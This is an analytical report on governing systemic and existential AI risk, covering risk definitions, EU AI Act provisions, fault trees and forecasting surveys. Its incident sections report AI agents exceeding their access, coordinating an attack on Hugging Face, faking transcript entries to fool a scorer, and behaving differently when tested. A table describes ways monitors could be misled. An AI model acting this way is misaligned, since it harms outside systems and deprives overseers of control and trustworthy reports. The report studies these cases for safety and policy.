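# Systemic and existential risks from advanced AI, and how to govern them when progress is fast

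## The risks, and why the speed of progress matters to governments

General-purpose AI models are computer programs that learn patterns from very large amounts of data and can then do many kinds of work, such as writing software, answering medical questions, drafting contracts and operating a computer on someone's behalf. The chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Frontier AI means the most capable of these models at a given time, including those not yet released. In November 2023 governments met at Bletchley Park in England to discuss the dangers of frontier AI, and the meeting led to a recurring review of the science, the *International AI Safety Report*. For its second edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) drew on more than 100 experts and grouped the dangers by cause. People may misuse a model, a model may malfunction, or the wide use of AI may harm society even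 when each system works as intended.

### The kinds of risk

Loss of control means that AI systems act outside human control and people cannot readily regain it. A chatbot that invents a legal precedent does not qualify, because its operator can correct it or switch it off. Bengio and colleagues distinguish an active form, in which AI systems undermine human supervision, from a passive form, in which people gradually lose control by relying on AI for so many decisions. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, three of the founders of computing, raised this worry, and recent gains in AI capability have revived it. Experts disagree about how seriously to take it. Some consider even human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour in time.

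Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Such a loss includes a future in which people survive but permanently lose any say over what happens to them. Loss of control and existential risk overlap, but each can occur without the other. For example, people might lose control of a system, suffer serious damage in one region and slowly recover. A pandemic that terrorists engineered with a model's help could threaten everyone even if every AI system did exactly what its user asked.

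Systemic risk is the risk of harm that spreads through connected systems or builds up across society, so that no single failure accounts for it. The term has long been used in finance, where it refers to the breakdown of an entire system rather than one of its parts, as Carey (2025) explains in *Regulating Uncertainty*. A familiar example is the 2008 financial crisis, which started with American mortgages. In 2003 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, applied the idea to health, transport, the environment and telecommunications. Connections in these systems can be both helpful and harmful. Air travel brings help to a disaster sooner, but it also carried COVID-19 around the world.

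The EU's AI Act uses "systemic risk" in a different sense, and places extra duties on developers of models that carry it. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines the term in point 65. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the model reaches so many users or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the developer to the firms that build products on the model. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

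The legal sense is narrower than the general one about where the risk comes from, but it covers many kinds of harm. *Recital 110*, an explanatory passage of the Act, lists major accidents, help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, failures of control, models that copy themselves or train other models, discrimination and disinformation. If a criminal used a frontier model to design a pathogen, that would therefore be a systemic risk in the EU's sense, whereas Bengio and colleagues classify it as malicious use. A slow loss of human skill through dependence on ordinary, older AI tools would be systemic in the general sense but would fall outside Article 3(65).

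Carey objects that the drafters used the term as a stand-in for their own uncertainty about these models, and so left developers to decide much of what it means. Point 63 also leaves a gap in the definition by excluding models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. A company's most capable model may be at that stage.

### Deep uncertainty

The AI Act uses the standard definition of risk, which combines the probability of a harm with its severity. Both are easy to estimate for car accidents. If one driver in twenty crashes each year and the average claim is €4,000, the expected cost is €200 per driver, and an insurer can set a premium. The insurer estimates the probability from the past accidents of similar drivers, a group statisticians call a reference class, and can refine the estimate by looking only at drivers of the same age or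 with the same type of car. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* points out that existential risk from AI has no reference class. No such catastrophe has happened, so there are no past cases from which to calculate a probability.

Analysts can estimate the risk from records of other kinds of events, but the estimate then depends on which events they choose. Freitas Groff (2023) tried a range of reference classes and ways of combining them, and put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2070 anywhere between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6. Freitas Groff took this as a reason for concern that does not rest on speculation. The range is much less useful for setting a budget, because the expected loss at the top is more than 1,600 times that at the bottom.

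Deep uncertainty means that experts cannot agree on the probabilities, or on the model that would produce them. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* adds a third kind of disagreement, over how to value the possible outcomes. Experts disagree about AI in all three ways. They dispute whether more capable systems will tend to resist control, how likely a catastrophe is, and how to weigh new medicines soon against a small chance of disaster later. Not every harm from AI is deeply uncertain, however. Investigators have good evidence on fraud with AI-generated media and on AI-assisted hacking, because these are already happening.

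### Why speed makes governing hard

If governments wait for deep uncertainty about a technology to clear, the technology becomes harder to control, as David Collingridge, a scholar of science and technology, explained in 1980. Early on, people can still change a technology's course, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they can see the harms, in Collingridge's words, "control has become costly and slow", because firms, jobs and habits have grown up around the technology.

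Genus and Stirling complain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018) that later writers cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with the rest of Collingridge's argument. To get around the dilemma, Collingridge proposed that a society keep several technical options open, choose designs that tolerate mistakes, favour decisions it can correct later, and keep any one technology from becoming too entrenched. The same reasoning favours many small units of production over a few very large ones that need specialised and expensive infrastructure. Frontier AI is moving in the opposite direction. Bengio and colleagues report that developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres.

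Even a very quick legislature would face Collingridge's dilemma, because the dilemma concerns what people know and when they know it. The pacing problem, by contrast, is the tendency of technology to change faster than the law that governs it. The phrase owes much to a project at Arizona State University that led to a book edited by Marchant, Allenby and Herkert (2011), *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*. In the book's introduction, Andrew Askland gives the example of privacy rules, which are often written for a version of a technology that has already changed. Marchant (2011), in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law*, writes that obsolete rules continue to govern some problems, while other problems get no meaningful oversight. The draft AI Act had the second of these failings. The Commission had proposed it almost two years before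 ChatGPT appeared, and negotiators had to add provisions for general-purpose models late in the process.

People who accept that diagnosis disagree about what to do. For AI, Marchant, in *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem*, prefers guidelines and other instruments without legal force, but concedes that companies are less willing to follow guidelines that cut into their profits. This concession weakens the case considerably where safety costs money. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) counts hundreds of proposals a year, at the US federal level alone, for laws aimed at particular technological threats. It argues that the law must not try to keep up with technology, however fast it moves, partly because the regulated industry may capture its regulator. This is a fair warning against statutes written around one product, which quickly become outdated, but it carries less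 weight for irreversible harms, since a law passed afterwards cannot repair them.

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) were mainly concerned with irreversible harm in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*. The 25 authors, who include several prominent AI researchers and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, circulated their warning in 2023 and published it in *Science* the next year. They wrote that governments had taken decades to confront climate change, and that decades could be too long for AI. Their central claim is that the costs of being unprepared "far outweigh those of premature preparation".

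They gave no calculation for this, and it is hard to see how they could have under such deep uncertainty. The claim depends on two judgements, that the worst harms would be enormous and that the downsides of early measures are small by comparison. The second judgement is more likely to be right for some measures than for others. A government that trains inspectors it turns out not to need has wasted some salaries, but one that bans a useful model may deprive people of large benefits. Bengio and colleagues tried to address the difficulty of timing with rules that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capabilities and relax if progress slows.

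The 2026 safety report calls the same tension the evidence dilemma, the choice between acting early on thin evidence and waiting until action may come too late. Bengio and colleagues give more weight there to the risks of haste than the *Science* paper did, noting that early measures can prove ineffective or even harmful and then become entrenched. They also explain that waiting may not bring much clarity, because researchers cannot reliably trace why a model produces a given output, companies keep much of what they know to themselves, and commercial pressure rewards a quick release. Some models now recognise when they are being tested and behave differently, so a dangerous ability can go unnoticed until the model is in use. Collingridge assumed that a technology's harms would become apparent with time. With AI, governments may have to fund the gathering of evidence and insist on access to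 it, and by the time they understand a model, a newer one may have replaced it.

### AI that helps to build AI

Unlike most earlier technologies that developed faster than the law, AI can speed up its own development. Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI models to build better AI models, and it comes in degrees. At the low end, an engineer asks a model to write part of a program. Further along, models run experiments that people have chosen, and later choose the experiments themselves while people check the results. Full automation would need no people at any step. The low end already existed in 2024, when Bengio and colleagues described AI assistance with programming, data collection and chip design.

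The overall speed-up depends heavily on how many of the steps in a research project AI accelerates. If AI makes half of the steps ten times faster and leaves the rest alone, the project takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of its former time, which makes it about 1.8 times as fast. If AI speeds up nine-tenths of the steps by the same factor, the project takes 0.1 + 0.09 = 0.19 of its former time and is more than five times as fast. The remaining human steps limit the overall speed until few of them are left, and then progress can accelerate abruptly. Shortages of data or energy could still slow it. Bengio and colleagues (in the safety report) consider it plausible that progress up to 2030 will slow down, continue at current rates or accelerate dramatically. They think an acceleration would probably come from AI's contribution to AI research.

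### Where AI stands in December 2026

The 2026 safety report by Bengio and colleagues covers evidence only up to December 2025, and some of it is out of date. It found that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, could reliably finish some programming jobs of about half an hour. The best models now often finish jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. In mathematics they have gone from olympiad questions to research. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a basic assumption about how hard certain problems are for computers, as The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026). METR, an independent group that evaluates models, estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) that the company's models were improving on well-specified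 tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought this was mostly because AI was helping with the research. Full automation has not arrived, however. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks taken from its own work, and none met its standard for staff on any task. Developers also have imperfect control over their models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) described four cases in which its models broke into real outside systems during security tests. In an October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report, METR nonetheless agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned Anthropic models had been low as of July, but mainly because of the limits of the models' abilities and much less because of the company's safeguards.

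A government that wants to be ready for severe harm under these conditions has eight tasks:

1. Describe the harm, step by step, in enough detail that officials can see where they might interrupt it.
2. Estimate how likely it is, and how far anyone should trust the estimate.
3. Decide how much to prepare when nobody trusts the probability. No-regret measures, which help in many possible futures and do little harm in any of them, are the natural place to start.
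4. Compare the speed of AI with the speed at which the state can notice a problem, decide and act.
5. Find out what is happening inside AI companies. This includes internal deployment, a developer's use of a model inside the company before or without public release. One means is the embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with roughly an employee's access.
6. Fix in advance what will trigger action. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which stated safeguards or actions fall due, and an if-then commitment is the promise or rule that a named action will follow.
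7. Gain time if safeguards fall behind, for instance through a waiting period during which a company may not use a new model to improve later ones.
8. Prepare for a crisis by building response capabilities, each of them an action with a definite target, such as containing a model that is already in use.

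## Describing how severe harm could happen

Officials can't act on the fear that AI might get out of control until someone spells out what would happen first, what would follow and who could step in. Engineers have long done this for reactors and aircraft. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) adapts their methods to AI. According to the paper, a usable scenario names the source of danger, the conditions that must already hold, the events in causal order, the points where a safeguard could work or fail, and the final harm. The paper finds that published AI scenarios rarely cover the whole chain, and that most measurement covers only what a model can do. Knowing how well a model writes malicious code is little help in estimating the likely damage without also knowing who would use it, against which target, and how well that target can defend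 itself.

### Fault trees and bow-tie diagrams

A fault tree starts from the outcome to be avoided, called the top event, and works backwards to its causes. An AND gate joins causes that must all occur, while an OR gate joins causes that are each enough on their own.

Suppose the top event is that a group of AI agents keeps running on computers where its developer cannot shut it down. This happens only if the agents act towards that outcome, have the skill to achieve it, gain access beyond their limits and are not stopped in time, so an AND gate sits directly below the top event. Access has an OR gate, because the agents could gain it through a badly configured network, a stolen password, an unpatched software flaw or an employee they persuade. A company has to close every one of those routes to block access, but it can prevent the top event by reliably blocking any one branch under the AND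 gate. Engineers look for minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures that produce the top event, because these are the most direct paths to disaster.

An event tree runs forwards from one initiating event, through the success or failure of each safeguard, to a range of outcomes. A bow-tie diagram joins the two kinds of tree, with causes to the left of a central event, consequences to the right, and barriers across the paths. Touzet and colleagues sketch a bow-tie for loss of control over a powerful agent. Their barriers on the left are deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour, limits on computing power and tools for inspecting a model's workings, and those on the right are human oversight, incident plans and an international shutdown protocol. The table follows one path through a fuller version, from left to right.

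| Link in the chain | Barrier | How the barrier could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Training leaves a model inclined to finish tasks by forbidden means | Tests before use | The model recognises the test and behaves well |
| Agents gain access beyond their limits | Isolated networks and few permissions | Someone configures the network wrongly |
| The agents' activity continues unnoticed | Automated monitors and human review | The volume is too great to read, or the model's stated reasons mislead the monitor |
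| Central event: the agents keep running where the developer cannot shut them down | Power to cut off machines and cancel passwords | Staff do not know which machines to cut off |
| The agents obtain money or more computing power | Identity checks at banks and cloud companies | Stolen accounts pass the checks |
| The agents damage services that people rely on | Manual fallbacks | Operators have let the fallbacks lapse |
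| Damage spreads across borders faster than people can repair it | Clean backups and a joint response | Governments disagree over who should act |

This layout shows who is responsible for each barrier. AI companies control nearly all the barriers before the central event, so governments can do little there except inspect and set rules. The barriers after it belong to cloud companies, banks, hospitals, power and water operators and the state, which can strengthen them without any AI company's cooperation.

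Readers can also mistake the diagram's seven rows for seven separate chances to stop the harm. A model that can recognise a test may be able to mislead a monitor too, in which case one cause defeats two barriers. Engineers look for such shared causes with common cause analysis, which *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026) lists among the standard methods in aviation.

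Severe harm can happen even when every part of a system works. For example, an operator may leave a working shutdown switch alone because they mistakenly believe the AI has the goals its designers intended. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) includes this case in a catalogue of causes. It uses system-theoretic process analysis, which examines the exchanges between a controller and the thing it controls without assuming that a part has to fail. Like any method, it can list only the causes that the people using it think of.

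### Loss of control

The early links in the table now have real examples. In July 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents. The company meant to keep them isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt reconstructed the episode for METR over six days at OpenAI in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They had access to more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents did and how they reasoned.

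The agents' motive was narrow. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how an automatic scorer worked. Many had received impossible tasks by mistake. They soon worked out how to produce the correct answers anyway, but expected the scorer to reject answers they had reached improperly. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never switched on that check.

Nobody had told the agents to cooperate, but one handed out hundreds of assignments, and others risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board when the attack began to spread quickly joined in, although their reasoning showed they recognised it as unethical and outside their task. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked entries. The fakes that the investigators found were small trials, and the agents' stated aim was always to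 fool the scorer rather than a person. But human investigators would have to rely on the same transcripts, so faked entries could mislead them too.

This is strong evidence of misalignment, meaning behaviour at odds with what a model's developer intended, on a scale nobody had documented before. It is much weaker evidence about catastrophe. The agents were trying to get a passing score. Their activity fell when many of their runs ended, for reasons the investigators could not establish, and Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July. Wijk and colleagues did not examine whether the agents would have done worse harm in other circumstances, how training had produced the behaviour, or what happened after 13 July, when, according to OpenAI, agents continued to compromise the company's own systems. They also had to delegate much of the reading to an AI model and, as Platformer noted, admitted they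 could not rule out that it had misled them.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, concedes that the July incident did minimal economic damage but argues that an equally misaligned swarm with greater abilities could have caused a catastrophe. That seems right. Whether this could happen soon depends on whether monitoring and training improve as quickly as the models do, and the July incident is not enough evidence to settle that.

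Other companies had smaller incidents. The four break-ins by Anthropic's models all happened in tests built by one outside partner, and a search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public code library, and 15 systems installed it. The model repeatedly asserted that its surroundings were simulated. When researchers replayed the episode with stronger signs that the target was real, it mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company and continued because the company shared a name with the fictional target. An internal research model stopped when it realised its mistake, but in most replays it continued.

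Anthropic found no coordination between agents, no concealment and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. In a simulated version of the test, its Mythos 5 model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two of its newer models did so about 30% of the time.

*Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reported that Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May 2026 and stopped once it identified them as real. Meta confirmed that one of its models had exploited a flaw in an outside service after a testing company mistakenly left internet access open, CTV News reported. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledged that Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions after the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given it internet access. That case is harder to attribute to a configuration error.

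Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, thinks the focus on rogue machines is misplaced. She argues that OpenAI neglected basic engineering that would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, and that the company benefits from crediting its products with intentions because this makes them look powerful and shifts the blame. She is probably right that proper isolation would have stopped the attack, and Anthropic accepts that it would have stopped its own four cases too.

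Her point does not remove the worry, as a fault tree shows. Bad engineering and bad behaviour are joined by an AND gate, so removing either would have prevented the harm. But a company that repairs only its networks still has a model that will misuse the next opening. Isolation is also only practical for tests, because a customer who hires an agent to manage email or repair software has to give it access to real systems.

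The doubtful part of this route is its central event, later on, when an agent has to hold out against people determined to remove it. No agent has yet done so. METR judged the risk from Anthropic's models low in July mainly because the models' abilities were limited. Those limits are a real barrier, but each new generation of models weakens it. The review behind that judgement, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), also had only Anthropic's own report as evidence.

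### Misuse for biological or cyber attack

In a misuse scenario, a person intends the harm. The attacker must get access to a capable model, either by bypassing the safeguards on a commercial service or by downloading a model that anyone can run. The model must then supply help that the attacker could not easily find elsewhere, and the attacker must turn that help into a working weapon or intrusion. Defenders must also fail to notice and contain it. Many people are willing to try. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including hacking, surveillance, fraud and biological misuse.

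For biological weapons, the main doubt is whether advice is enough to produce a working weapon. In the 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but its attempts at biological attack still failed. Laboratory skill comes from practice, and a chatbot cannot do the laboratory work. This objection was very strong when models could do little more than repeat textbooks. It is weaker now that models can act more like a patient expert who diagnoses each failed attempt, which is close to what the cult lacked. Bengio and colleagues note that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 after tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices, though this does not prove that a novice would succeed. A government can still strengthen barriers that work regardless of what the models can do, such as controls on materials and early detection of outbreaks.

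The evidence on cyberattacks is much better, because they have already begun to rise. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (November 2026). In the spring it had received fewer than 200 a month, so the daily rate had risen about eightfold. Many of the breaches probably involved AI, but we can't tell how many from the number of reports. By early December the FBI was warning of AI-enabled campaigns against critical infrastructure around the world, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (December 2026).

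The number of known security flaws also grew. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026) reports more than 100,000 for the year by mid-November. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to AI. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (October 2026) reports that Microsoft alone fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October, more than in any full year before 2026.

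Sceptics can find much reassurance in the same figures. The British agency thought the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new in kind, and believed that good security practice would prevent nearly all of them. The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%. Defenders can also use AI to find and repair flaws, which leaves fewer for attackers to exploit.

But a steady share of a doubled total means about twice as many exploited flaws, roughly 1,400 compared with fewer than 700. Finding flaws has also become easier than fixing them. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, November 2026) reported VulnCheck's count of a public list of flaws found by Anthropic's AI. The list marked 217 as fixed, while Anthropic had reported a further 4,866 to the software's maintainers. Good security practice may well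 stop nearly all attacks on an organisation, but small hospitals and town water companies often cannot afford to follow it.

None of these numbers records a catastrophe. To cause one, an attacker would have to disable an essential service, in many places or for a long time, and keep its operators from restoring it. The autumn figures show that attempts are becoming cheaper and more common, but they give little evidence of whether the worst attempts would succeed.

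### Concentration of power

Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse. In August 1991 a coup in Moscow collapsed after elite troops declined to storm the Russian parliament building. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) warns that AI could remove this protection. A small group that controls the most capable systems could use them in place of soldiers, officials and analysts who might refuse. The paper considers systems that are openly loyal to a leader, systems with loyalties built in secretly, and exclusive access to abilities useful for seizing power, such as hacking and strategic planning.

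A small group could use AI to take permanent control of a country in five steps. First, AI becomes able to do the work that a government's power depends on. Second, a few people gain control of that AI. Third, they use it to overcome the army or, if they already command the army, to overcome everyone else. Fourth, courts, legislators, rival firms and whistleblowers fail to stop them in time. Fifth, the new rulers make their position permanent, which is easier when surveillance and enforcement no longer require the consent of millions of people.

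The third link looks very weak for a company, because a lead in software would not easily give it control of a territory. The police can arrest its executives, its data centres are at known addresses and depend on public electricity, and competitors tend to have similar models within months.

The objection is much weaker for a president or a general, who already commands the police and the army and lacks only their unconditional obedience. Even for a company, it depends on the gap between competitors staying small and on outsiders knowing how large it is. If AI did most AI research, a company could widen a modest lead without outsiders knowing. The safeguards are mostly old ones applied to AI. They include requiring several people to approve sensitive uses, building government AI systems to refuse unlawful orders, and letting outsiders check a model for hidden loyalties before the state depends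 on it.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a route to severe harm in which nobody has to seize power. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people deliberately control them, through votes, laws and purchases. These institutions have also always needed people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers, parents and audiences, and an institution that treated them too badly risked strikes, emigration, revolt or decline.

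AI could weaken the second kind of influence first. Firms that replace staff with cheaper and better AI outcompete those that don't. As wages shrink, governments get more of their revenue from companies that own AI and less from workers, so they have less reason to do what workers want. Rich firms lobby for laws that favour further automation, while AI-made news and entertainment make these changes feel normal. Each change weakens the people who might have resisted the next one. The process ends in an extreme form of passive loss of control, in which people may still vote and shop but no longer influence important decisions and have no practical way to reverse this.

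Retired people's political power is evidence against this account. They do little paid work, yet in many democracies they are among the most powerful groups of voters, because the law protects their votes and property whether or not anyone needs their labour. Legal protection that works for a fifth of the population might also work for everyone. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take a similarly calm view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They regard AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and think this doesn't require drastic policy.

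Kulveit and colleagues would probably answer that pensioners live among officials, police officers and judges who expect to retire themselves one day, and that no society has tested those rights without such people enforcing them. States that live off oil revenue are a partial test, and many give their citizens little say in government. Norway is an exception, but it had strong democratic institutions before it found oil. The comparison therefore gives some support to both sides. Existing institutions can survive citizens' loss of economic leverage, but it is unwise to wait until after that loss to build them.

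Evidence for this route will arrive slowly, and each step may look like a convenience that people chose freely. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, already see effects building up gradually in employment and education. A government could start tracking a few quantities now, such as the share of tax revenue that comes from wages, or the number of public decisions that an official can still explain and overturn.

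### How systemic harm differs from one large accident

A bow-tie diagram needs a central event, and gradual disempowerment doesn't have one. Many other systemic harms involve hundreds of small events that do serious damage only because they happen together or trigger one another.

Failures happen together when organisations share a component. Imagine three hospitals that each rely on an AI model to schedule operations, and that any such model fails on one day in a hundred. If the hospitals use separate models that fail independently, at least one model fails on about 3% of days, but all three fail on only one day in a million (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01). If they share one model, all three hospitals are affected on one day in a hundred. The average number of failures per hospital is the same in both cases. But when a shared model fails, no neighbour can take the patients, as one nearly always could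 if the hospitals used separate models.

Ordinary software has already produced failures of this kind. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and airlines and hospitals in many countries had to cancel flights and appointments on the same day. The AI companies' testing incidents also had a shared cause. The companies compete and have separate models and safety teams, but they all depended on one supplier, Irregular, which ran the test in which Gemini broke out. A spokesperson for the firm told Sabin that the same security problems had led to the incidents with other developers' models.

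AI adds another source of correlation, because copies of one model tend to respond to the same situation in the same way. The hundreds of agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face, more than 90% of those active, did not decide independently. Many were copies of the same model, and they were reading the same messages. If thousands of firms use such copies to trade shares or manage stocks of medicine, an unusual day could lead all of them to make the same mistake at once.

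A cascade, by contrast, passes from one system to another. For example, a cyberattack cuts the power, the power cut stops the telephone masts, and without telephones the repair crews cannot coordinate. Each fault may be ordinary and fixable, but the faults can spread faster than engineers can fix them. Qiao and colleagues expect AI risks to spread this way as models move from answering questions to carrying out tasks, because an error can then pass through software tools, office procedures and social networks, growing as it spreads.

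The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in 1984, after the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, that some systems are so complex that even flawless management cannot prevent accidents. He concluded that society might have to redesign or abandon them. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) is more optimistic, arguing that accidents that do limited damage are useful because they show people what to repair. It compares the Hugging Face attack with the Morris worm, a student's experiment that infected about a tenth of the internet in 1988 and prompted the founding of the first computer emergency response team.

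The comparison is persuasive for accidents that stay small and that investigators can reconstruct. It is less reassuring about timing, since according to the essay the network of response teams took until about 2005 to mature. A harmless accident also won't always come first. Dependence on a shared model can grow for years without causing trouble, and an inspector who visited the three hospitals one at a time would find each 99% reliable.

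## Estimating how likely the harm is

A government that has mapped the routes to severe harm also needs some idea of how likely each one is, because two equally detailed scenarios can differ a thousandfold in likelihood. Experts disagree widely about the likelihood of the worst outcomes. According to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, considers it effectively zero. Many of the AI experts surveyed for the paper knew machine learning well but had little exposure to the main ideas of AI safety, which may explain some of the disagreement.

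Other well-known estimates fall in between. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Yoshua Bengio's 2023 estimate of a 20% chance that AI "turns out catastrophic", and Dario Amodei's estimate of a 10–25% chance that something goes catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization". The two estimates may not refer to the same event, and neither necessarily refers to extinction.

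In November 2026, Paul Christiano, who pioneered the training of AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Forbes Australia, *'Sock puppets'*, November 2026). He knows very well how companies train their models, but this was a judgement, and he gave no percentage or calculation to support it. His worry is that training rewards models for high scores rather than for actually helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading.

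The agents that attacked Hugging Face fit this description closely, since they were trying to satisfy an automatic scorer. But the incident is much better evidence for the mechanism than for the deadline, because it gives no reason to expect a takeover in three years rather than ten, or to expect one at all. "High risk" could mean 15% to one listener and 60% to another, so if three years pass without a takeover, nobody will be able to say whether Christiano was wrong.

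### Surveys of researchers

A large survey at least avoids relying on one unusually alarmed or relaxed expert. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had recently published at six leading AI venues. They were asked for the probability that AI advances would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5%, while the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very high figures. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents put the chance of an outcome that bad at 10% or more.

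The answers are not fully consistent. Grace and colleagues asked a second group how likely it was that people's inability to control AI would cause the same outcome. The median answer was 10%, higher than the first group's 5% for AI causing it in any way, even though the broader possibility must be at least as likely. A third group, asked only about the next 100 years, also gave 5%, although the first group's question had no time limit. Questions about timing produced an even larger inconsistency. The combined forecast gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance of being able to take over every occupation only by 2116.

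Only 15% of the researchers contacted took part, and nobody knows whether the others were more or less worried. Estimates can depend heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of around 50% among people at a Harvard University event, who answered a slightly different version of the first question before the event began. The wording and the two years of AI progress between the surveys may explain some of that tenfold difference, but much of it is probably due to who chose to attend.

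Researchers' forecasts of progress can also change a great deal in a short time. In a similar survey 14 months earlier, Grace and colleagues found a combined forecast that machines would have an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2060, 13 years later than in the 2023 survey. The change suggests that researchers could not reliably predict how fast AI would improve, despite knowing how it works. It doesn't show that they were wrong about extinction.

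### Forecasting tournaments

Researchers who build AI aren't necessarily good at predicting its effects, so another approach is to ask people with a record of good predictions. Superforecasters did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting contests, mostly on questions about politics and economics over the next year or so. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts to forecast threats from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They worked in teams for months, explained their reasoning in writing and tried to persuade one another, and those who did this well earned money.

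Forecasters cannot be rewarded for correctly predicting extinction. Tetlock (2022) acknowledged in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting tournaments suit the subject badly, because the stakes are extreme and feedback on accuracy is slow. The organisers therefore used reciprocal scoring for the distant questions, rewarding participants for predicting each other's forecasts. This encourages effort, but it can also encourage participants to move towards the answer they expect from everyone else.

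The AI experts' median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%. A quarter of them gave 0.25% or less and a quarter gave 12% or more. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, and three-quarters of them gave 1% or less. For a less extreme outcome, in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the medians were 12% for the AI experts and about 2% for the superforecasters.

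Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. Some of their written reasons were that an AI might persuade the operators of critical systems to hand over control, or that it might instead look for resources in space and leave people alone. Sceptics argued that people in deserts, in forests and on remote islands would be hard to kill. That is a good argument against extinction, which the tournament defined as fewer than 5,000 survivors. It does not apply to a future in which billions of people survive without any say over what happens to them, so the superforecasters' 0.38% is not an estimate of existential risk as a whole.

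In a later project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. Much of the disagreement came from broader differences over how the world works, which a debate about AI was unlikely to settle.

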